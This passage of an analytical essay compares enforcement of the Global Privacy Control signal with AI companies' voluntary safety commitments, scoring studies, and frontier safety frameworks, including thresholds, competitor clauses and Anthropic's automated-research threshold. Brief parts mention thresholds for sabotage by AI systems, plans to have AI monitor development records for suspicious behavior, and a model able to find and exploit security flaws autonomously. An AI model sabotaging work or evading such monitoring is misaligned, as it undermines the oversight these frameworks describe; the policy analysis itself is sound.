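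The privacy company webXray ran a more direct test in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies*, it visited 7,634 popular websites twice from a residential address in California, once with GPC on and once with it off. With GPC on, it still found advertising cookies on 55% of the sites. webXray also calculated a failure rate for each advertising company by dividing the number of cookies set with GPC on by the number set with it off. The rate was 86% for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft. Meta's standard tracking code didn't check for the signal.

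All three companies disputed the audit. Google said it rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of its products, according to 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out*. In The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds*, Microsoft said that it stops sharing a user's data for personalized advertising when it receives GPC, but that some of its cookies are necessary for operations. Meta called the audit a marketing ploy and said website operators can override the signal. CalPrivacy's director welcomed the attention to opt-out rights but declined to comment on the findings.

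webXray does have something to sell. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes that it markets its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations and to businesses checking their own compliance. Its founder, Timothy Libert, used to lead cookie policy at Google. He presumably knows how Google's cookies work, but he also gains if companies fear lawsuits.

The companies have a legal point, because California restricts selling and sharing data and does not ban cookies. If an advertising company handles the data only as the site's service provider, setting a cookie might be lawful. That defense is weaker for a cookie like IDE, which webXray often saw Google set and which exists to support personalized advertising, according to Google documentation that Rasaii and colleagues cite. But an outsider can't see what Google's servers do with the cookie when they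 receive an opt-out signal. The audit is good evidence that the signal changes much less than users would expect, and weaker evidence that more than half of popular websites are breaking the law.

Since January 2026, California has also required sites to tell visitors that they have honored the signal. Grigsby (2026), in *GPC Opt Out*, describes a OneTrust banner that displayed this notice above a large "Accept All Cookies" button. After he pressed the button, the settings page listed his opt-out as honored but showed every category of cookie switched on.

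### Ten penalties in four years

In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million for failing to disclose that it sold personal information and for ignoring GPC. The next case on CalPrivacy's list of GPC examples came almost three years later, and enforcement has sped up since then.

| Date | Company | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million |
| July 2025 | Healthline Media | $1.55 million |
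| September 2025 | Tractor Supply | $1.35 million |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million |
| March 2026 | PlayOn Sports | $1.1 million |
| 2026 | Ford | $375,703 |
| November 2026 | Polaris | $910,986 |
| November 2026 | Hertz | $1.55 million |
| November 2026 | Filson | $218,000 |
| November 2026 | FedEx | nearly $3 million |

These are all California opt-out cases, but the penalties don't show what ignoring GPC alone would cost, because several of the companies had other failings. Disney's penalty concerned opt-outs on Disney+ and Hulu, and the company must also monitor its compliance for three years, according to Paul Weiss' *California Privacy Updates Q1 2026*. On the vehicle maker Polaris's site, a "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracker, according to De La Torre's *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (2026). The same investigation produced Minnesota's first case under its own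 privacy law. CalPrivacy announced Hertz's fine in *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026), on the same day as a much smaller one for the clothing company Filson, according to the Digital Compliance Bureau's *California Opt-Out Fines*. FedEx is the least clear example, because Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking* reports that the company gave visitors no chance to opt out but doesn't mention a signal.

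For a typical website, the expected penalty is still small. Suppose that all 4,170 sites where webXray found advertising cookies despite GPC were breaking the law, and that each was equally likely to be the target of one of the seven cases from 2026. Each site's chance of a penalty that year would have been about 0.17%. The six fines available to webXray, from Sephora's to Disney's, averaged $1.39 million, so the expected fine would be around $2,300. A site that earns $1 million a year from advertising and receives GPC on 10% of its visits would lose more than that by honoring the signal, between $4,000 and $52,000 based on the two estimates of what tracking is worth.

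This is a rough calculation. Large companies face a higher risk than small ones, and a settlement also brings lawyers' bills and years of supervision. The fines could also be much larger, because the law allows $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional. Sephora's $1.2 million equals only 480 violations at the lower rate. But the estimate fits Libert's complaint that big technology companies "can just pay fines forever".

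It also doesn't explain why so many sites complied by early 2024, when California had announced only one GPC penalty. Most likely, they complied because consent software could handle the signal automatically and most visitors never sent it. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo supported GPC, but according to Pixel Envy's post on the audit, Chrome and Safari had not yet built it in.

### Every browser from January 2027

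The California Opt Me Out Act, which the governor signed in 2025, requires every desktop and mobile browser to offer an opt-out signal by January 1, 2027. Mahoney (2026), in *California's Opt Me Out Act*, calls it the first such law in the country. Users still have to turn the signal on. On December 4, 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) opened the formal comment period on its proposed changes to the rules for these signals.

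Nobody knows how many people will use GPC. In Zimmeck and colleagues' survey, 94% of participants said they would turn it on, but saying so is much easier than doing it. DNT reached 17% of American Firefox users.

If use of GPC grows, honoring it will become more expensive, as honoring DNT did before the advertising industry abandoned it. The industry can't abandon a statute, but individual companies can comply badly and hope to avoid being caught. The next few years should therefore show whether California's penalties are large and frequent enough to keep companies complying as costs rise. If compliance held up after a large rise in signals without more enforcement, the cost-based explanation would look doubtful.

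### A signal the industry liked

The Transparency and Consent Framework, the advertising industry's own system, spread without any browser's help. A website shows visitors a consent banner, usually from an outside software provider, and the banner's software stores their answer in a cookie that advertising companies can read. Hils and colleagues found the framework's second version on 6,726 of the 100,000 most popular sites in February 2021, less than three years after the framework first launched. They put GPC's adoption at fewer than 10 websites, but it was only four months old.

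The framework is also far more complicated than GPC. Its second version lets users accept or refuse ten purposes and two special features, and set preferences for each advertising company. Complexity is therefore a poor explanation for why privacy signals fail, at least when companies want the signal to succeed.

Companies wanted this signal because it collected consent they could rely on under European law. Most banner providers asked by default for consent on behalf of every company registered with the framework. Some of those companies could keep using a visitor's data even after she clicked "Reject all", by claiming a "legitimate interest" in it, unless she found a separate menu and objected there. The law created demand for signals in both Europe and California, but the European one helped companies keep using data, while GPC only tells them to stop.

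The European Union may yet give browser signals a stronger legal basis. Zimmeck told CalPrivacy's board in August 2026 that Article 88b of the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law, supports machine-readable privacy preferences. According to his slides with Goldberg and colleagues, the EU wants to solve the problem of cookie banners, but the article's "future is uncertain". Until something like it passes, using GPC in Europe depends on national regulators interpreting existing law in the same way and agreeing to enforce it.

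### How much of this was the law?

GPC has done better than DNT. Zimmeck and colleagues cite a DNT-era study that found only two of hundreds of advertising networks respected DNT. At least 1,411 websites were passing GPC on to their partners by December 2023, and companies that ignored it have paid millions of dollars.

But other changes besides the law could account for some of the improvement. By then, websites had consent software that could respond to a signal for them. GPC also required less of companies. Other states passed similar laws, and by March 2026 eleven states required businesses to honor GPC, according to Grigsby.

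The *Washington Post* example avoids most of this difficulty. The site, the software and the signal were the same for both visitors, but only the one with a California address got an opt-out. This is only one site, and Hausladen and colleagues note that California's law has also led some companies to offer opt-outs in states with weaker laws or none. Still, the difference between those two visits is hard to explain without the law.

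The effect of regulatory backing is harder to separate from that of an agreed meaning, because California supplied both, but the timing gives some indication. By August 2022, California's rule was two years old, and the state's attorney general had said publicly that the rule covered GPC. The state announced its first penalty on August 24. That same month, only 12% of the sites that Zimmeck and colleagues tested for the US Privacy String were recording opt-outs. A clear legal duty had evidently achieved little without visible enforcement, although some of those companies may not have heard of GPC.

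## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

Outsiders can't check an AI company's promises the way researchers could test Global Privacy Control, because the testing and security work happen inside the company, so studies of these promises depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish. By the end of 2024, the companies had published evidence that they were keeping about half of their promises to the White House. Of the sixteen companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, ten met the deadline, though one of those published only a draft.

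### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a program to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

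Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, citing a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. That is decent but not excellent agreement, since two people awarding about the same number of points at random would agree roughly half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

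The scores are based only on what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, not on leaks or news reports. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it signed in July 2024 and so had only about five months to publish anything.

A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only the sixth promise, on public reporting, committed companies to publish. A company could secure its model weights very well, tell nobody, and score zero. It might have a good reason for secrecy, because a detailed description of its defenses could help a thief.

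Secrecy is a worse excuse for a low score on the fourth promise, to pay outsiders who report weaknesses, because a reward can't attract reports if nobody knows about it. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this promise, and most of them probably had no such program for AI. There is still some doubt, because Salesforce credited itself with keeping the promise through its existing bounty program. Wang and colleagues gave it no point because it did not specify that the program covered its AI systems.

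The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Does cost explain which promises companies kept?

The averages varied a great deal from one promise to another.

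| Promise | Average score | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | 84% among the eight companies that make them |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Two companies showed that they had empowered a trust and safety team |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only two showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
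| Red-teaming | 35% | Two companies covered every risk in the text |
| Helping with society's greatest problems | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The first figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or images got the points automatically. The last is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The gap comes from Palantir, which they list among the eleven companies that scored zero but give full marks in their detailed scores. With either number, the last figure is the lowest of the eight.

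If cost explains the pattern, companies should have done best on promises that cost little or helped them sell something. Public reporting is the cleanest test because the companies had promised to publish, so silence counts against them. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Fifteen listed inappropriate uses, which presumably also helps them when a customer misuses the product. Only five published any safety evaluations, which cost money to run and may contain bad news.

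Other results fit the cost explanation less well. Nvidia could easily afford a bounty program but scored zero on that promise. Explaining AI to the public needn't be expensive either. Marking AI-generated images and audio takes real engineering, yet the eight companies that generate them did better on this promise than on any other. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that sets a common format for recording where content came from. Marking content looks like a coordination problem, as the format of the Do Not Track signal was.

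Cost also explains little of the difference between companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members probably had more safety work to do and more to lose by slowing down. But they also employed safety staff and had public reputations to protect, while some of the others hardly built models of their own and had few model weights to guard. Nobody has published what each promise costs to keep, so any ranking by cost is partly guesswork.

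### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework for severe risks was easier to check because it had a deadline. In the text reproduced by AGORA, that deadline was the French summit, which opened on February 10, 2025.

| What the company had published | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| A framework by the French summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
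| A draft by the French summit, with a full version in August 2025 | xAI |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks from frontier AI | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

Four more companies later made the same promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from two of them, Magic and Nvidia, but none from 01.AI or MiniMax. That brings the total to 12 of 20 companies. METR counted twelve in March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, and still counted twelve that December, so the companies that missed the deadline generally didn't publish late, at least not that year.

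These missing frameworks are the clearest breaches in the record, since the companies promised a document by a set date and did not produce it. Some had been enthusiastic when the UK government announced the commitments in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit, and Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, called AI safety a crucial responsibility. Zhang later signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. But the Future of Life Institute found that neither Zhipu nor Mistral had published a framework by June 2026.

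Z.ai answered the Institute's questionnaire, and the reviewers judged it more open than other Chinese companies. They said it deferred to government guidance on the most extreme risks. Mistral did not answer the questionnaire. IBM summarized how it already governed AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

More companies fail under a stricter reading of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, compared what each company had published with every part of the Seoul text. Nine days after the French summit opened, it reported that most of the sixteen companies had fallen short on at least one part, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Meta has since told the Future of Life Institute that it has implemented most of its framework.

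### Late and missing documents

Several well-known complaints about AI companies concern late or missing documents. These complaints look less clear-cut when compared with the wording of the companies' commitments.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on March 25, 2025, and opened it to free users within days. It did not publish a model card until April 16. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

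The White House text calls for reports on significant new public releases but sets no deadline, so a card published three weeks after release doesn't plainly break the promise. Still, "experimental" is a weak excuse for the delay when anyone could use the model, and people had to decide whether to rely on it without the information the card was meant to give them.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments with the same release. They objected partly to how little Google had disclosed about outside testing. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments. In the relevant sentence of the commitments, companies agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. A company could therefore comply without involving any outsiders, as long as it said so.

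OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson said the model was not a frontier model and would not get one. Under the Seoul definition, a frontier model must "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". OpenAI already had stronger models, so it was reasonable to say that GPT-4.1 fell outside this definition.

The White House text is harder to apply. For the July 2023 signatories, it covers models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" and gives GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, GPT-4.1 was covered, because it was clearly better than GPT-4. If it means the day a model is released, GPT-4.1 probably wasn't. The text doesn't specify which, and OpenAI preferred the reading that required less of it. A month later, OpenAI published some of the model's safety results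 on a new web page.

xAI did publish something by the Seoul deadline, but it labeled the document a draft, applied it only to future models, and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that second deadline, which it had set for itself, by more than three months. xAI does not appear to have explained the delay publicly.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also found a gap in the finished version. The Seoul text requires "explicit processes" for a model that reaches a threshold. The institute's December 2025 index credited xAI with setting numerical thresholds but found that it did not specify what it would do if a model crossed one. By the summer of 2026, the reviewers still saw no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model. If they are right, xAI published a draft framework on time but still has not added the required processes, which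 are the most important part.

The timing of tests is a less familiar case. The Seoul companies agreed to assess risks before deploying a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after "some period of broad internal use". The Seoul commitments leave unclear whether letting employees use a model counts as deploying it, and they ask companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". So OpenAI may well have kept to the wording while thousands of its staff were using a model that outsiders had not finished testing.

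### The record in 2026

No one has repeated Wang and colleagues' study on newer evidence, so the best recent source is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, the Institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. The Institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

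The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't reconstruct a score as they can from Wang and colleagues' 480 published decisions. Much of the evidence again comes from the companies, and the Institute acknowledges that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. Five companies also answered its survey, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

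Seven companies appear in both this edition and the one from a year earlier.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The average for these seven companies rose from 1.40 to 1.47, but the Institute had added indicators and changed the panel, so such a small change doesn't mean much. Six of the companies improved slightly, while xAI's score fell by almost half. The two newcomers, Alibaba and Mistral, scored 0.87 and 0.33, and no company got a B overall.

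These grades measure safety in general, not how often companies keep their promises. Only three of the 37 indicators track formal voluntary agreements with governments. Two others give companies credit for answering the Institute's own survey and for endorsing the superintelligence statement it organized, so a company could keep every promise it made in Seoul and still lose marks on both.

The Index contains some evidence about particular promises. All the companies with frameworks were among the signatories in Seoul. The Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs more than a year after the deadline. On information sharing, the Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had exchanged information about threats and dangerous capabilities, but it did not disclose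 which companies had shared what. OpenAI told the Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, although it regularly publishes reports on people who misuse its products.

The promise to protect model weights scored lowest in 2024 and remains the hardest to check. The Institute does not try to grade companies on it, because they so rarely disclose how well they protect their weights.

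A second recent study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored twelve frameworks and found a median of about 18%. It concluded that the commitments were often too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them. That helps explain why there are careful counts of which companies published a framework but no comparable count of which companies followed one.

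### The most expensive promise

Keeping the Seoul promise to withhold an overly risky model could cost a company far more than writing a framework, since it might have to give up its best product while its rivals sold theirs. The cost explanation predicts that companies would retreat from this promise first.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all retreated from their safety commitments by 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. In a progress report before the French summit, OpenAI (2025) said it could continue developing only models that scored "high" or below after safeguards. The reviewers found that it had since left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. The Seoul text lets companies' approaches "evolve"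 if they explain the changes publicly, but it makes no exception for what competitors do.

These changes don't show that any company has released a model it had committed to hold back. They make such a breach less likely, because companies no longer have to meet the original terms.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is evidence on the other side. The company refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. No law required it to refuse. It was following its own policy, not the White House or Seoul commitments, and the refusal may have won it some customers and employees. Still, the decision was expensive, and a simple theory that companies keep only cheap promises would not have predicted it.

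### Did the promises change what companies did?

A company can keep a promise without changing anything if it only promised what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues' scores can't rule this out because they come from a single date. The researchers also searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, but the first companies didn't sign until July, so companies may have earned some points for things they did before they promised to do them.

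The seven companies that signed in July 2023 had an average score of 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so a two-month head start can't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues think the first group's existing practices were probably closer to the commitments, which would mean the White House had started with the companies most likely to score well.

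OpenAI's promise to publish a framework is an example of a commitment that recorded existing practice. When the company reported on its Seoul commitments in February 2025, it pointed to the Preparedness Framework, which it had published in 2023. The UK government had allowed for this in its announcement by asking companies to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". Anthropic's first framework also dated from 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul summit.

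The promise probably did influence the other seven companies that published on time. Six of them published in February 2025, the month of the French summit, and it is unlikely that six companies on two continents independently decided to write such a document then. The promise called for a specific document by a set date, and officials and journalists at the summit would notice which companies hadn't published one. This doesn't show that the companies then changed how they operated.

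It would help to compare signatories with other companies, as King and Lenox did with chemical manufacturers, but there are few companies to compare. Of the nine in the 2026 Index, seven signed in Seoul, and five of those have published frameworks. The two that didn't sign, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have none. If five of the nine had published for reasons unrelated to signing, there would still be a one in six chance that all five were signatories. Both non-signatories are also Chinese and work under different rules.

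A better test would apply the same 30 indicators to evidence from before July 2023 and to similar companies that never signed. If the signatories had risen from 40% to 53% while the others rose from 20% to 33%, both groups would have improved by 13 points, and there would be no visible sign that the promises had an effect. If the others had stayed at 20%, the evidence that the promises worked would be much stronger, especially if the signatories had improved most on what they had promised.

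The most informative evidence is in the companies' internal records rather than their published documents. Those records would show whether the companies increased their security budgets after signing, how often a test result delayed a release, and whether anyone cited the commitments when arguing for the delay. Regulators can sometimes demand such records, but under a voluntary promise the company decides whether anyone sees them.

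## Do frontier safety frameworks have an agreed meaning?

The Seoul commitments left each AI company to choose its own thresholds, tests and safeguards. Do Not Track had a similar gap, because an advertising company could link to whichever rules it claimed to follow. But W3C's working group had to argue over a single definition of "tracking", and its failure to agree on one was public. AI companies have never had to agree on a shared definition of danger. Each can publish one that suits it, so there is no deadlock, but "below the threshold" can mean different things at different companies.

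### Three detailed frameworks and a thinner one

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The description of Google's approval process comes from a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
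| Thresholds | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, one for automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels", with "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas |
| What follows | Protections that Anthropic plans to apply whatever its competitors do | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Security and deployment measures, and a written safety case before broad release |
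| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| Who may change the rules | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in running the company | OpenAI | Google |

The companies don't agree on which dangers need a threshold. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is about cyberattacks, so a model could match Astra's hacking ability without crossing any of them. Anthropic says it addresses dangers outside the policy in other ways, such as through its rules for users.

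OpenAI's own list has also changed. In 2025 it stopped tracking mass manipulation under its framework and said it would handle the problem through its terms of service (Fortune, 2025). Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets new legal requirements, gives harmful manipulation its own risk tiers.

xAI's policy is thinner. METR credits xAI with describing who is accountable for the policy and how the company will update it. But xAI is missing from METR's lists of companies that say when they would halt development, how often they test, or how they get a model to show its full abilities in a test. This fits the gap that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found: an outsider can learn which test results would worry xAI, but not what xAI would do about them.

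### A novice and a biological weapon

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for models that give people with little training substantial help toward making a biological weapon, and their definitions sound alike.

Anthropic's threshold covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High threshold covers models that can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

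How much a new model appears to help novices depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical trial, 10% of novices complete a set of planning tasks with 2021 tools, 28% with AI models already on sale, and 30% with the new model. The new model triples the success rate compared with 2021 tools, but adds only two percentage points compared with models already on sale. OpenAI has committed to the 2021 baseline. Anthropic doesn't specify a baseline for this threshold, although a footnote to its separate threshold for novel weapons refers to the best models of 2023. A company without a fixed baseline could compare each model with the previous one and never find a significant increase.

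A model crosses Anthropic's threshold only if it can also help deploy the weapon. A model that could help with production but not with anything afterward would cross OpenAI's threshold but arguably not Anthropic's.

Neither Anthropic nor Google has published a test score that settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024 and says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will use to decide. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests followed by a broader assessment of the model, and says the company applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level.

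If Anthropic decides that the model has crossed its threshold, it will keep or improve the protections it already uses, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include software that screens for dangerous requests and answers, special access for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and measures against theft of the model. Anthropic recommends that every developer in this position make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet that standard itself but says it cannot guarantee that it will.

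OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. If one in every 1,000 attempts to misuse the model got past the safeguards, readers could not tell from either company's wording whether that was good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally give no required level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

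Anthropic and OpenAI would probably respond to this model in similar ways, by screening what users ask and guarding the weights. The wording of their frameworks matters more if something goes wrong, because an outsider would struggle to prove that either company had fallen short of its framework.

### What counts as doubling the pace of research?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a good test of how precise a framework can be, because the company has worked hard on the definition and an outside group has checked its figures. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the previous rate, AI doing much of the research is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

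"Twice the rate" means achieving two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means making that gain in one year.

Anthropic took several attempts to reach this definition. In February 2026 it described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant overall progress. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

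By then, Anthropic may have been very close to the threshold. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view.

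On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 concluding, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress across models. But Zinner notes that some of the forecasts are confidential, so readers can't assess the basis for the announcement themselves.

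Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring that it had crossed a threshold it had set for itself. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing on an earlier version of the filing, repeats TechCrunch's caution that a prospectus is both disclosure and marketing. Investors may like to hear that a company's research is speeding up.

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. It plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' tendencies, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

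### If a competitor is less careful

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with ones that depend on what its competitors are doing.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or is about to have a model past the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

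Suppose instead that three companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead, and its competitors are not all careful, so neither promise to delay applies. This might be when the public most wants somebody to slow down. But if Anthropic slowed down, it could fall behind without stopping the careless company. A website that honored DNT while its competitors kept tracking had a similar problem.

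Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises don't cover. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any much better safeguard a competitor has adopted, if it can do so at similar cost. But it won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own competitor clause, under which it may "adjust" its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). Fortune took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical-level model if a rival had already released a similar one.

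OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches conditions to the clause. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The public announcement is probably the most useful condition, since it would let outsiders know that OpenAI had used the clause. But OpenAI itself decides whether a competitor's protections are comparable and whether relaxing its own would increase the risk.

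Anthropic and OpenAI both now say they want joint action. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a planned policy on how fast AI research should proceed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonized frameworks and for collective action so that safety keeps up with capabilities. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own.

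### Why the companies rewrote their rules

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. It had decent reasons for some of the changes. The first version required evaluations every three months, which Anthropic found led its staff to test often instead of testing well. That version also required a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in a model's scale, which nobody knew how to measure with confidence. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to establish the margin. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal, extended the interval between evaluations to six months, and dropped the fixed margin.

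The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people it had to stop. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks in question. The argument may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet eight days before Anthropic first applied it, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

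Anthropic's main argument for the 2026 rewrite was that pausing alone would be futile. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is coherent, and the compliance condition supports the same conclusion. But Anthropic also said the situation "has not yet arisen". It expected the unconditional promise to become too burdensome to keep, so it gave the promise up before anyone had learned whether a pause by a leading company would persuade others to follow.

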